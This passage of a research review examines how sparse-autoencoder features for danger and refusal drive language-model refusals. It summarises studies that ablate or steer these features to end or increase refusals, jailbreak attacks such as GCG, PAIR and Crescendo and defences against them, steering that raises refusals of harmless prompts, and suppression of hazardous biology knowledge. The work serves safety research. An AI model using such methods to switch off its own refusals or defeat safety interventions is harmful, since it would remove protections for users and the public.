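DeLeeuw's comparison of refusal rates, which didn't use SAE features, suggests that even a model's behavior may not follow severity closely. Llama 3.2 1B refused 30% of the benign prompts and 91% of the hazard-adjacent ones, while Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 83% and 95%. Gemma 2 refused a quarter to a half of the prompts about growing psilocybin mushrooms, which are illegal but not toxic, but none of the hazard-adjacent biology prompts. He concludes that refusals in some models may follow legal status and taboo more than physical danger. However, the mushroom figures come from only three or four prompts per group, and the biology result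 comes from the original prompts that had caused so much hedging.

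## How do danger features lead to a refusal, and what happens when they are turned down?

A danger feature can cause a refusal only if it affects the words the model writes next. The earliest evidence of this effect comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a question about how to make methamphetamine and the first word of a reply, "I", then computed how much each feature contributed to "cannot" as the next word. The general harm feature contributed the most by this measure.

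Ranking first by attribution doesn't show how much the harm feature matters to the refusal. Suppose the logit for "cannot" is 8 higher than for the alternative, the harm feature has an attribution of 0.6, and 200 other features have 0.03 each. The harm feature is 20 times as influential as any other, but removing it would lower the gap only from 8 to about 7.4, and the model would still refuse. Templeton and colleagues report no ablation of the feature on this prompt. Their evidence that attribution predicts the effect of ablation comes from the prompts about Kobe Bryant and about John wanting to be alone.

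The choice of words to compare also affects which features are found. Comparing "cannot" with "can" would pick out features that affect whether Claude refuses or helps, whereas comparing "cannot" with the average of all words would also favor features for ordinary grammar. Claude's refusals usually begin with "I", so part of the decision may happen before the point where the researchers measured it.

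For the Kobe Bryant example, Templeton and colleagues also tested a question about his team's biggest rival. The features for Bryant and the Lakers still had large effects, but those for California and Los Angeles had little effect because the answer no longer depended on them. A similar check for the drug request would use a harmless question about methamphetamine, such as how it damages teeth. If the harm feature were active but contributed little to the answer, that would suggest it contributes specifically to refusing. Templeton and colleagues don't report such a check.

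### Tracing a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku from the request to the reply. It uses cross-layer transcoders, which are related to SAEs and let researchers estimate how strongly one feature contributes to another in a later layer. An attribution graph shows the features and their estimated contributions, ending at one output word.

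When a user asked how to make a bomb, the graph for the "I" that opened Claude's refusal had roughly these steps:

1. The word "bomb" activates features for bombs and other weapons.
2. These combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb.
3. Those features activate others for requests about dangerous weapons.
4. Together with features for a conversation between a human and an assistant, these activate a group of features for harmful requests and refusals.
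5. That group makes "I" more likely as the first word of the reply.

The fourth step may explain why a model can summarize a news report about a bombing without refusing. The report would activate the bomb features, but nothing in it would look like a user asking for help.

Some refusals also require the model to make a small inference. Claude will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but not with both, because the mixture produces a toxic gas. Neither word is alarming alone, so a monitor that checked only for features of dangerous substances could easily miss the request.

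To see whether the pattern held more widely, Lindsey and colleagues made graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts. Several dozen features were consistently influential when Claude refused, and they were strongly connected to each other. Some responded to a particular danger, such as backdoors in the context of hacking, and were mostly active on ordinary documents. They fed into features that responded to many kinds of harmful request, usually in a conversation with an assistant. These in turn fed into refusal features deeper in the model.

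The researchers suggest that a model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining, and that later training connects them to general features for harmful requests. They found very few refusal features in dictionaries trained only on pretraining text, which fits this account. If so, the model already knows what a nerve agent is before chat training, which only has to teach it how to respond when somebody asks for one.

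When asked which sport an unknown person plays, Haiku apologizes and says it can't find a record of him. Features for being unable to answer seem to be active by default in conversations, and the features mentioned earlier for familiar people and things suppress them. Refusals of harmful requests work differently because something has to switch them on, so results about one kind of refusal may not apply to the other.

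The graphs show how features contribute to each other, but not what determines which earlier words the model attends to. In one of Lindsey and colleagues' examples, the key step seemed to happen in that missing part. They warn of a significant chance that their method would miss important safety-relevant computation.

### Turning down harm features in Gemma and Llama

Yeo and colleagues looked for a similar path in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and tested it by changing the features. They took harmful questions from a public dataset and kept the seven categories with refusal rates above 80%, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. For each category they selected a small set of features that influenced refusal.

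Yeo and colleagues treated features that appeared in the sets for all seven categories as refusal features, and those that appeared for only some categories as harm features. The idea is that a feature for violence should matter only for violent requests, while a feature that produces refusals should matter for requests in every category.

They then turned the harm features down and measured how much the activity of the refusal features fell:

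$$\text{suppression rate} = \frac{A - A'}{A}$$

Here $A$ is the activity of the refusal features in an ordinary run and $A'$ is their activity after the change. If the activity falls from 10 to 5.2, the suppression rate is 0.48. The researchers measured activity on the special tokens that close the user's turn, where refusal features are most active. They also recorded the fall in the probability that the reply would start with "I", as refusals usually do.

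| Measure | Model | Harm features turned down | Random features turned down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression rate of refusal features | Gemma | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Suppression rate of refusal features | Llama | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Fall in the probability of "I" | Gemma | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Fall in the probability of "I" | Llama | 0.37 | 0.04 |

Turning down the harm features roughly halved the activity of the refusal features in both models. In Llama, turning down random features had more than a third as much effect, so part of the 0.51 drop may come from disturbing the model in general.

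The random set was 100 times as large as the set of harm features, but it may still have been a weak control. Scaling an inactive feature changes nothing, so even a very large random set may have changed the model's activity less than a few active harm features did.

In a separate experiment, Yeo and colleagues counted how often the models gave harmful answers. Turning down the shared features weakened refusals far more than turning down the category-specific ones, even those for the category they were testing. In Llama, turning down only the category-specific features had little effect.

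Harm features may affect Llama's refusals mainly by making the refusal features more active, which would explain why turning them down did little in this experiment. While the researchers changed one set of features, they held the other at its original values, so turning down the harm features couldn't make the refusal features less active. When the refusal features were free to change, turning down the harm features lowered the probability of "I" by 0.37.

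Turning down Gemma's specific features weakened refusals more, even with the refusal features held in place, so the specific features must also affect the reply in some other way. Yeo and colleagues found that Gemma's harm features are also active on the tokens just before the reply, and suggest that they may influence refusal directly. The simple chain from harm features to refusal features therefore fits Llama better than Gemma.

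Refusals of requests about child abuse and adult content were the hardest to weaken in both models, even when the researchers turned down the full set of features for those categories. The researchers suggest this is because these requests are so extreme. The models may have additional features for them that the small sets left out.

### A missing refusal isn't always a harmful answer

A model that stops refusing may still not give a useful answer. When Yeo and colleagues intervened more strongly on Llama than in their main experiments, it sometimes repeated the word "the" over and over. Asked for advice on starting an illegal business, it gave generic tips on starting a small business from home. A test that only searches for phrases such as "I cannot" would count both replies as harmful. Llama Guard, a model that checks text for safety, also often flagged nonsense as unsafe. The researchers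 therefore used a classifier that checks whether a reply does what the harmful request asked.

They also measured how much turning down the selected features hurt performance on unrelated tasks, using GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table compares turning down these features with removing the whole refusal direction.

| Test | Model | Unchanged | Features turned down | Refusal direction removed |
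|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma | 62.2% | 60.1% | 59.8% |
| GSM8K | Llama | 83.7% | 84.2% | 84.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma | 73.7% | 72.9% | 69.4% |
| ARC-Challenge | Llama | 81.7% | 77.6% | 81.1% |

In Gemma, turning down the features reduced accuracy slightly less than removing the direction did. In Llama, turning down the features lowered accuracy on the science questions by about four points, while removing the direction lowered it by less than one. Llama's prediction error on its own replies to ordinary instructions also rose by about 54% when the features were turned down, but only 3% when the direction was removed. Removing the single direction was therefore the more precise change in Llama, even though working with individual features is supposed to allow more precision.

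The researchers did much more damage to Gemma when they turned down features they had picked only for being more active on harmful prompts. Its GSM8K score fell from 62.2% to 23.2%. Here too, a feature's activity on dangerous text was a poor guide to what it does.

### Are the two sets really harm and refusal?

The main weakness in this account is the rule for sorting features. A feature that matters in all seven categories could represent refusal or harm in general, like the one in Claude. If Gemma or Llama had a similar general harm feature, Yeo and colleagues' rule would probably classify it as a refusal feature, and the path they measured might run from specific harms to harm in general.

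Many of the shared features in the paper have labels about caution, safety or needing approval, which suits a refusal feature. But the label of one shared feature in Llama concerns violence and the consequences of conflict. If that label is right, the feature seems to be both a danger feature and a refusal feature.

Another problem is that the search for candidates began with features whose directions were close to the refusal direction, so the shared and specific sets point partly the same way. The average cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.23 for the shared features and 0.19 for the specific ones, a small difference for two sets that supposedly have different functions.

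This overlap could produce some of the measured effect by simple geometry. Suppose an experiment lowers ten harm features by 4 each. If each has a cosine of 0.19 with the refusal direction, the stream moves by

$$10 \times 4 \times 0.19 = 7.6$$

against the refusal direction. Ten random features would have cosines scattered around zero, and their contributions would mostly cancel. The refusal features would then become less active even if no later layer had used the information about harm to decide whether to refuse.

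The effect would still be real, because the same harm features push the residual stream toward refusal in an ordinary run. But it would be less clear that the model represents harm and refusal separately. A better control would use features that are equally close to the refusal direction but unrelated to harm. Yeo and colleagues didn't include this control.

In the main comparison, they also chose and tested their features on the same data. They did this deliberately because they wanted to find what causes refusals on those prompts, and they say they were not aiming for generalization. In the experiment with seven categories, every category helped to define the shared set, so it is not very surprising that the set worked on all of them. Choosing the shared features from six categories and testing them on the seventh would be more informative.

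Some evidence suggests that the shared features matter beyond the prompts that defined them. Features selected for individual prompts from a different dataset had an overlap of more than 60% with the shared set. In both models, the shared features were also much less active on disguised prompts that succeeded than on plainly worded versions of the same requests.

### Evidence from other searches

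Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025) had already traced SAE features that activate the refusal direction and found harm features directly upstream of it. Yeo and colleagues point out that this left open whether changing the harm features affected the reply directly or through refusal features downstream. Because Lee and colleagues used the refusal direction as their target, they didn't need to sort features by how many categories they appeared in. But their conclusion depends on what the direction represents. If it represents harm in general, they found specific harm features that activate a general harm direction.

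Prakash and colleagues used a stronger control. On 861 harmful prompts, they found features whose zero ablation led to harmful answers on 33% of the prompts in Gemma and 70% in Llama. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen features that were active on each prompt, which led to harmful answers on only five prompts in Gemma and none in Llama. Ending a refusal therefore depends on which active features the researchers remove.

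Across all the prompts, the search picked out 110 different features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma, most of which, as noted earlier, had labels about programming or punctuation. Three people used the labels and strongest activating examples to judge which kinds of harm a sample of Llama's features concerned. Only 13.42% of their answers matched the kinds of harmful prompt on which the features were active. A feature can apparently be necessary for a refusal even when people cannot tell from its examples how it relates to danger.

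In an ordinary run, 77 of the 110 features that mattered in Llama and 1,656 of the 2,538 in Gemma were inactive. When Prakash and colleagues ablated only the active features instead of the full set, the number of prompts that got harmful answers fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. They conclude that the inactive features are backups that help restore the refusal once other features are ablated.

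Backup features would explain why turning down one danger feature often has little effect. But in Llama, some of them may have no real role in refusal and may have become active because the ablation disturbed the token that marks the start of the text. After the ablation, 74% of Llama's backup features became active on special tokens, and about 97% of those did so on the start token. That token often carries extremely large values, which Delisle and Tan found can make SAE features look important by accident. Yeo and colleagues excluded the start token for a similar reason. This explanation fits Gemma less well, because only 16% of its backup activity was on the start token.

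Turning down a second group of features, found by looking for interactions with the first, was enough by itself to end refusals in 89% of the cases tested in Llama, compared with 3% in Gemma. Llama's refusals seem to depend on several groups of features, so "the refusal features" of a model may not be a well-defined set. The features found may also depend on which SAE is used. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30% of their features, and they recommend repeating the search with several SAEs.

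Several of these findings suggest intermediate steps between danger and refusal. Yeo and colleagues found that some features appeared in several, but not all, of the seven categories, and these often concerned violence, legal terms or consequences. They speculate that a model might go from harm to legality, then consequences, then refusal, though nobody has tested this order. Prakash and colleagues also found features for legal or regulatory content in Llama, which would fit DeLeeuw's impression that some models refuse based more on legal status than on physical danger.

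Outside SAE research, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Their result doesn't depend on Yeo and colleagues' rule for sorting features, so it makes the separation more believable. It is weaker evidence about which SAE features relate to harm and which to refusal.

### What the refusal direction consists of

*Risk and Refusal* (2026), a paper on how models respond to users with suicidal thoughts, tested the effect of removing the refusal direction in Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful instructions. Removing it ended most refusals in both models, while removing a random direction of the same size left refusals about as common as before. The effect therefore depends on which direction is removed, but the test doesn't show what the refusal direction represents.

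Earlier work found that a direction in a model's activations controls refusal. Lindsey and colleagues' results on Haiku are consistent with this, but suggest that the directions found in that work may represent harm in general rather than refusal itself. Another explanation they offer is that Haiku may have had stronger safety training than the models in earlier studies, so that stopping its refusals would require a change further upstream, among the harm features.

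Kazei found something very different in Qwen3-1.7B, where the refusal direction is largely the mixture of style features mentioned earlier, such as hedging, apology and the standard opening words. The feature for the opening words was active on every refusal, but also on 49% of wrong answers, so the model didn't always refuse when it was active.

Most of these features seem to mark a tone without producing the matching words. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, yet the model never apologized, and pushing the residual stream strongly along that feature's direction didn't make replies open with an apology. Only the feature for the opening words was shown to affect how the reply began.

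Kazei also pushed the model away from refusal along the direction his trained classifier had found. The model then gave wrong answers to up to 77% of the questions it had refused, while still correctly answering at least 93% of those it had answered correctly before. The direction therefore seems to control whether the model opens with a refusal, not whether it knows the fact. Each figure comes from about 30 questions. Random directions of the same size had no comparable effect at moderate strengths, although a strong enough push along an unrelated direction can also weaken refusals.

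All 147 refusals in the dataset were admissions of ignorance, given in response to questions about events after the model's training data ended. Many began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", which is not how a model usually refuses a request for a bomb recipe. Kazei says he didn't test whether his direction is the same as the one for harmful requests.

The two accounts may differ partly because researchers find the direction in different ways. Arditi and colleagues used a difference of averages, which captures the subject of the prompts as well as the reply. When Kazei took a similar difference for his questions, it picked up their topic and how recent the events were, while his classifier picked up mostly tone and opening words. The two directions were 63 degrees apart. For harmful requests, a difference of averages would include harm, as Lindsey and colleagues suspect, and a classifier trained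 to predict refusals of the same requests might find mostly style.

Kazei's result may also depend on his SAE, which was trained on the base version of Qwen and explained only about half the variance of the activity he studied. If chat training creates new features for refusing, as the results on Haiku suggest, this SAE may have had no match for them and represented them with features for hedging and official language instead. Yeo and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem in Gemma. An SAE trained on the base model reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 to the original, and further training on conversations raised that to 0.98. Repeating Kazei's analysis with an SAE trained on chat activity would show how much of the refusal direction is style.

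## What happens when danger or refusal features are turned up?

Turning up a danger feature can make a model more likely to refuse, or more likely to write the dangerous content. If later layers use the feature to detect harmful requests, strengthening it should make refusal more likely. Claude's general harm feature probably works this way at ordinary strengths, judging by its part in the methamphetamine refusal. But a feature for scam emails also represents a kind of text, and strengthening it can lead the model to write scam emails.

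Which effect is larger may depend on which tokens the feature is raised on. An active scam feature describes the request while the model reads the user's message, and the text so far while the model writes its reply. Text that begins as a scam email usually continues as one. Clamping raises the feature on every token in both the message and the reply.

In the scam-email experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet described earlier, clamping the feature to a high value overrode a refusal, which is an example of the second effect. Templeton and colleagues also clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20 times its maximum. Claude then alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it, as if the feature both produced the content and marked it as hateful.

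These are single demonstrations at values far beyond the normal range. The scam email is weaker evidence than it looks because the user had asked for one, so anything that broke the refusal could have produced it. When He and colleagues pushed Qwen3 models along a randomly chosen feature, refusals of harmful prompts fell almost to zero. A large push can apparently stop a model from refusing, regardless of what the feature represents. The hate feature's effect is harder to explain this way, because a random push seems unlikely to produce racist abuse.

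### Turning up a refusal feature

Developers who want a model to refuse more can raise a refusal feature. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer, then examined one reply in which the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of that reply. The researchers clamped candidates from this set and kept the one that most consistently increased refusals on 250 test prompts.

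In 2026, He et al. repeated the approach on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. Both groups used the WildGuard and XSTest prompt sets. WildGuard contains harmful and harmless prompts, including jailbreaks. XSTest includes harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program).

| Model and strength | Test set | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
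| Phi-3 Mini, clamped to 10 | WildGuard | 58.3% → 90.7% | 6.0% → 40.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini, clamped to 12 | WildGuard | 58.3% → 96.0% | 6.0% → 68.4% |
| Phi-3 Mini, clamped to 12 | XSTest | 90.5% → 94.0% | 21.6% → 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, clamped to 2.5 | WildGuard | 59.8% → 80.0% | 3.1% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | WildGuard | 26.3% → 40.1% | 4.3% → 18.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | XSTest | 59.5% → 76.0% | 4.4% → 9.6% |
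| Qwen3-4B | WildGuard | 40.5% → 54.9% | 4.4% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | XSTest | 68.5% → 95.0% | 3.2% → 51.6% |

Refusals of harmful prompts rose in every row, but so did refusals of harmless ones. If a model had become better at telling the two apart, the gap between the columns would be wider. On WildGuard, Phi-3 Mini originally refused harmful prompts 52 percentage points more often than harmless ones. This gap fell to 50 points with the feature clamped to 10 and to 28 points at 12. The gap also narrowed for Qwen3-4B on both test sets, but it widened for Llama on WildGuard, from 57 to 68 points, and for Qwen3-1.7B on XSTest. In most of these cases, though, the feature mainly made the model more likely to refuse prompts of either kind.

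O'Brien and colleagues also report that Llama's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 8% to 60.65%. Their table also lists 60.65% as Llama's steered score on mathematics problems, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

The steered models also did worse at ordinary tasks. With the feature clamped to 10, Phi-3 Mini's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 68.8% to 58.6%. At 12 it fell to 36.0%, not far above the 25% that guessing would give. Its score on GSM8K, the mathematics word problems, fell from 82.5% to 70.0% at 10 and 35.6% at 12. Llama's scores fell by about 9 points on MMLU and 18 on GSM8K.

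He and colleagues ran no general benchmarks with steering on, so it is unknown how much steering weakened the Qwen models' abilities. They found that stronger steering increased refusals of harmful prompts only up to a point, after which refusals fell to near zero. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot" or "As an AI", so the models steered with a random feature may have stopped refusing only because they were no longer writing sensible text.

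O'Brien and colleagues also tested Crescendo, an attack that leads a model toward a harmful answer over several turns. On average, it succeeded 55.9% of the time against the unsteered Phi-3 Mini and 32.6% with the feature clamped to 12. A system prompt (standing instructions) that told Phi-3 Mini to consider safety before answering reduced this slightly further, to 29.4%, and lowered its MMLU score by less than a point. The system prompt was less effective on WildGuard, where it raised refusals of harmful prompts only to 69.5%. It also made the model refuse 55% of the harmless XSTest questions.

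Bhargav and Zhu (2025), in *Feature-guided SAE steering for refusal-rate control using contrasting prompts*, compared contrasting prompts to choose which features to steer.

### Restoring what a jailbreak suppresses

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called CC-Delta, which starts from pairs of prompts. One prompt is a plain harmful request, and the other contains the same request word for word inside a jailbreak, such as instructions to play an immoral character. CC-Delta compares feature activations only on the tokens of the request, which are the same in both prompts, so any difference must come from the surrounding text.

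For each feature $j$, they average its activation over the request's tokens in each prompt and take the difference:

$$\Delta_j = \text{average over pairs of}\ \big(\bar{a}_j^{\text{plain}} - \bar{a}_j^{\text{jailbreak}}\big)$$

A statistical test keeps the features that change in a consistent direction across pairs, and a ranking favors those whose typical change is large relative to its variation. The method then adds the average difference back while the model runs:

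$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha \sum_{j \in S} \Delta_j\, \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,j}$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected features and $\alpha$ sets the strength. When a jailbreak lowers a feature, this turns it back up.

In Llama 3.1 8B, jailbreaks lowered the activation of all 25 top-ranked features, and 19 of them were never active on the request inside a jailbreak in the training data. The top feature's average activation fell from 11.9 to 2.7. This fits Yeo and colleagues' earlier finding that shared refusal features are much less active on disguised requests that succeed. But the labels don't support calling these danger or refusal features. The top feature's label is about legal limits on speech, and other labels are about musicians, healthy drinks and Java programming. Assogba and colleagues deliberately ignored labels when choosing features, and they say it remains difficult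 to explain the model's behavior using individual features.

They used five kinds of jailbreak to select the features, then tested four models on these and seven new kinds. Their safety score is 100 minus the average harmfulness of the replies on a 100-point scale. They also measured MMLU, fluency and the ability to follow precise instructions, such as a required word count. For each steering method, the table shows the safest setting that lowered none of these three measures by more than 10 points. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) steers along a difference of average activations, without an SAE. The last column shows the effect of a reminder in the prompt to behave responsibly.

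| Model | Unchanged | CC-Delta | CAA | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 |

CC-Delta made all four models safer and lowered their MMLU scores by less than 3 points, a much smaller loss than O'Brien and colleagues saw. Instruction-following fell more, by 7 to 9 points. In Llama, the reminder produced a higher safety score than CC-Delta without reducing instruction-following.

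The safety score covers any harmless reply, including nonsense, so it isn't a refusal rate. When the researchers removed the limit on losses, CC-Delta's safety score reached about 99 in every model, but fluency fell to zero in Gemma 2 9B and Llama and to 20 or less in the other two. They also tested steered models on OR-Bench, a large set of harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake. As safety rose, compliance with these prompts fell more slowly than instruction-following or fluency.

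Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *REINS* that raising refusal features isn't enough when other features still support a harmful reply. They wrote 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks, such as a question about laundering money through a film's crowdfunding campaign. They report that earlier SAE methods either changed too little on these requests or seemed safe only because the output collapsed. Their method raises refusal features at the start of the reply and sets features that support the harmful continuation to zero throughout. They report that it led to fewer harmful replies and more proper refusals.

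Two things make the test hard for the earlier methods. Ding and colleagues revised the prompts until Qwen3.5-4B-Base, one of the two models tested, answered most of them harmfully. Both models are also base versions, in which refusal features may be weaker or missing. The scarcity of such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's pretraining dictionaries suggests this.

### What the SAE does by itself

An SAE can change a model's behavior even when nobody changes a feature. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) took six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and replaced the activity at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, leaving out the reconstruction error. They then attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of odd-looking tokens that makes a model comply when added to a harmful request.

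The median success rate of GCG fell from 55% in the original models to 19% in the models with an SAE. For BEAST, an attack that doesn't use gradients, it fell from 19% to 10%. The paper is inconsistent about what these figures measure. The main text describes attacks optimized against the model being tested, but a figure caption describes attacks made for the original model and then transferred. If the caption is right, the result is less impressive, because an attack tuned to one version of a model often fails on a slightly different one.

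The success rate of attacks made for the original model depended on how much the SAE discarded. In Gemma 2 9B, these attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with an SAE that used about 11 features per token and 21.2% with one that used about 310. Saiyed and colleagues suggest that the SAE acts as a bottleneck that removes details the attacks rely on. It can also remove details the model needs to refuse. At some layers, plain harmful requests succeeded more often with the SAE in place. At a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 23.9% of them succeeded.

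The benefit against ready-made jailbreak prompts depended on the method used to judge the replies. With one classifier, the average jailbreak success rate was 23% without the SAE and 16% with it. With another, the rates were 45% and 41%, a difference within the margin of error. A search for refusal phrases found no real difference.

These results matter for any steering experiment that passes only the SAE's reconstruction to later layers. Suppose a model answers 55% of attacks, inserting the SAE lowers this to 19%, and raising a refusal feature lowers it further to 15%. Comparing the final rate with the untouched model's would attribute a 40-point drop to the feature, although it caused only 4 points of it. A fair baseline would be the model with the SAE inserted and no features changed.

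O'Brien et al. and Assogba et al. avoid this problem by adding the error back, and He et al. avoid it by adding the feature's direction straight to the residual stream. The unmodified model is therefore a reasonable baseline for all three. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an ablation in which the decoded activity replaces the original, so the choice of baseline matters more.

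### Off-target cost

Steering a feature can damage abilities or answers it wasn't meant to change. *Evaluating feature steering*, an October 2024 study by Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues at Anthropic, examined this by steering features related to social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet. Raising a feature that was active on discussions of gender bias changed the model's gender bias, as expected, but also its age bias. Moderate steering left general abilities largely intact, while stronger steering damaged them. The study was about bias, but steering danger features carries the same risk of unintended changes.

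O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered Phi-3 Mini's benchmark answers, so refusing too often doesn't explain its lower scores. The model got more questions wrong in every subject category and chose option C far more often than the other options.

The researchers also raised a feature for Western philosophy in the same model to check whether refusal was the problem. This sometimes lowered benchmark scores more than raising the refusal feature did. The model brought up philosophy in unrelated answers and made false claims, including that Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come from the steering method, at least with this small SAE, rather than from a conflict between safety and ability.

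The overlap between features offers one possible reason. A push of size $s$ along $\mathbf{d}_i$ moves the stream along another feature's direction by

$$s\,(\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j)$$

If two feature directions have a cosine similarity of 0.1, pushing the residual stream by 40 along one also moves it by 4 along the other. That could exceed the other feature's normal activation, and a large dictionary may have thousands of features with this much overlap. Clamping also causes this shift on tokens where the original feature would be inactive, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem. O'Brien and colleagues didn't test any mechanism, and they say the cause of the losses remains unclear.

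Steering only when a request looks dangerous should spare most harmless requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering when a separate classifier is uncertain about a prompt, and Ding and colleagues have a version of their method that turns on only for prompts judged high-risk. The result then depends on the classifier. Steering never starts if the classifier misses a disguised request, and when the classifier is confident that a request is harmful, the developer could have the system refuse without steering. Conditional steering is therefore most useful when the classifier is uncertain.

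### Are features better than simpler steering vectors?

Steering a fixed set of features by fixed amounts is a form of vector steering. In the CC-Delta formula, the sum over features doesn't depend on the current token, so a developer can compute it once and add the same vector at every token. Assogba and colleagues checked that this gives virtually the same activations as running the SAE, which takes 13 to 29 times as long. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* likewise averages the directions of a few refusal features into one vector, and compares it with vectors made from random features and random directions. Clamping is different because the size of the change depends on how active the feature already is.

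So the practical question is whether an SAE helps researchers find a better vector. Features did better in the seven-concept comparison by Templeton and colleagues, described earlier, though its design gave them an advantage.

A later benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), found instead that even simple baselines outperformed SAEs at steering. Assogba and colleagues suspect that earlier work, including AxBench and the study by O'Brien and colleagues, did poorly because it used only a handful of features and relied too much on automatic descriptions. CC-Delta often needed tens to hundreds of features. O'Brien and colleagues did steer with just one feature, but they chose it by testing its effect on refusals rather than by relying on an automatic description. *SAEs are good for steering – if you select the right features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) also attributes poor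 results to feature selection.

CC-Delta's results partly support this explanation. With both the token matching and the statistical test removed, the method made Llama safe only by ruining its output, so using SAE features wasn't enough on its own. Token matching didn't help CAA, which suggests that the SAE made the careful comparison possible. These tests covered only Llama, where CC-Delta had its largest lead.

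CC-Delta's lead over CAA was clearest against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies. With losses of up to 25 points allowed on each measure, CC-Delta raised Llama's safety score from 17 to 67, while CAA raised it only to 18. The lead was smaller in Gemma 2 9B, at 34 against 22, and CAA did better than CC-Delta in that model on the kinds of jailbreak that both methods had learned from.

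CAA may also be a weak baseline here. The original version compares replies that show opposite behavior, but Assogba and colleagues adapted it to compare whole prompts. The resulting vector therefore includes the style and subject of the jailbreak text as well as its effect on the request. They didn't test the refusal direction found by Arditi and colleagues, which would be a more natural comparison because adding it makes models refuse.

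Defenses that don't steer the model also did well. With OpenAI's moderation service screening prompts, the four models had safety scores between 79 and 84 on the main set of jailbreaks, higher than CC-Delta reached within the 10-point limit. CC-Delta could reach higher scores, but only with larger losses. Assogba and colleagues gave the filtered models the same ability scores as the originals because a filter doesn't change the model. Those ability scores don't account for any harmless requests the filter would block.

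## Does suppressing danger features remove harmful knowledge, or only harmful output?

Suppose a model answers 60% of a set of four-option questions about dangerous viruses correctly, and only 27% after researchers suppress some of its biology features. Guessing would give 25%. The drop could mean that the model has lost the knowledge, that it still has the knowledge but doesn't use it in its answers, or that the intervention disrupts the model so badly on biology text that it can't answer anything on the subject.

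A disrupted model should also do badly on harmless questions close to the topic, write nonsense, or choose the same letter regardless of the question. Pushing its activations in a random direction should do about as much damage as suppressing the features. To tell hidden knowledge from lost knowledge, researchers can check whether the knowledge shows up in another task or comes back after further changes to the model. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) uses a test of this kind, checking whether the relevant features can be restored inside the model.

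Most SAE experiments suppress features by clamping them, which changes the model's activations while it runs but leaves its weights alone. The original knowledge is therefore still in the weights, as Farrell and colleagues acknowledge. Whether the model can use that knowledge while the clamp is on is an open question.

### Suppressing biology features in Gemma

Farrell and colleagues tested two small chat models, Gemma 2B and its successor Gemma 2 2B, on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. It has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. Gemma 2B answered 560 correctly (44.0%), compared with about 318 expected from guessing. To help exclude lucky guesses, the researchers kept only the questions each model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 for Gemma 2B. For Gemma 2 2B, they report 1,522, which can't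 be right because it exceeds the total number of questions. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) applied the same filter in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning* and got 522.

Even these questions don't all test knowledge of biology. Gemma 2B got 39 of the 172 right in every order of the answer options without seeing the question. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-Bio questions, and options such as "All of the above" are usually correct.

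The researchers looked most closely at one feature from the middle of Gemma 2B, which represents evolutionary biology rather than weapons and is active on text about natural selection, mutations and adaptation. They tested it on a question about why captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. When they set the feature to zero, the probability of the correct answer stayed above 0.99, and slightly negative values also changed little. At around −20, the model chose a wrong option with a probability above 0.99.

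Zero ablation probably failed because the model had other sources for the same information, such as other biology features, the words of the question and the reconstruction error. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) points out that editing a feature can't change the reconstruction error. Setting the feature to a large negative value did work, but ordinary text never produces a negative activation, so this doesn't show that the knowledge was stored in that feature.

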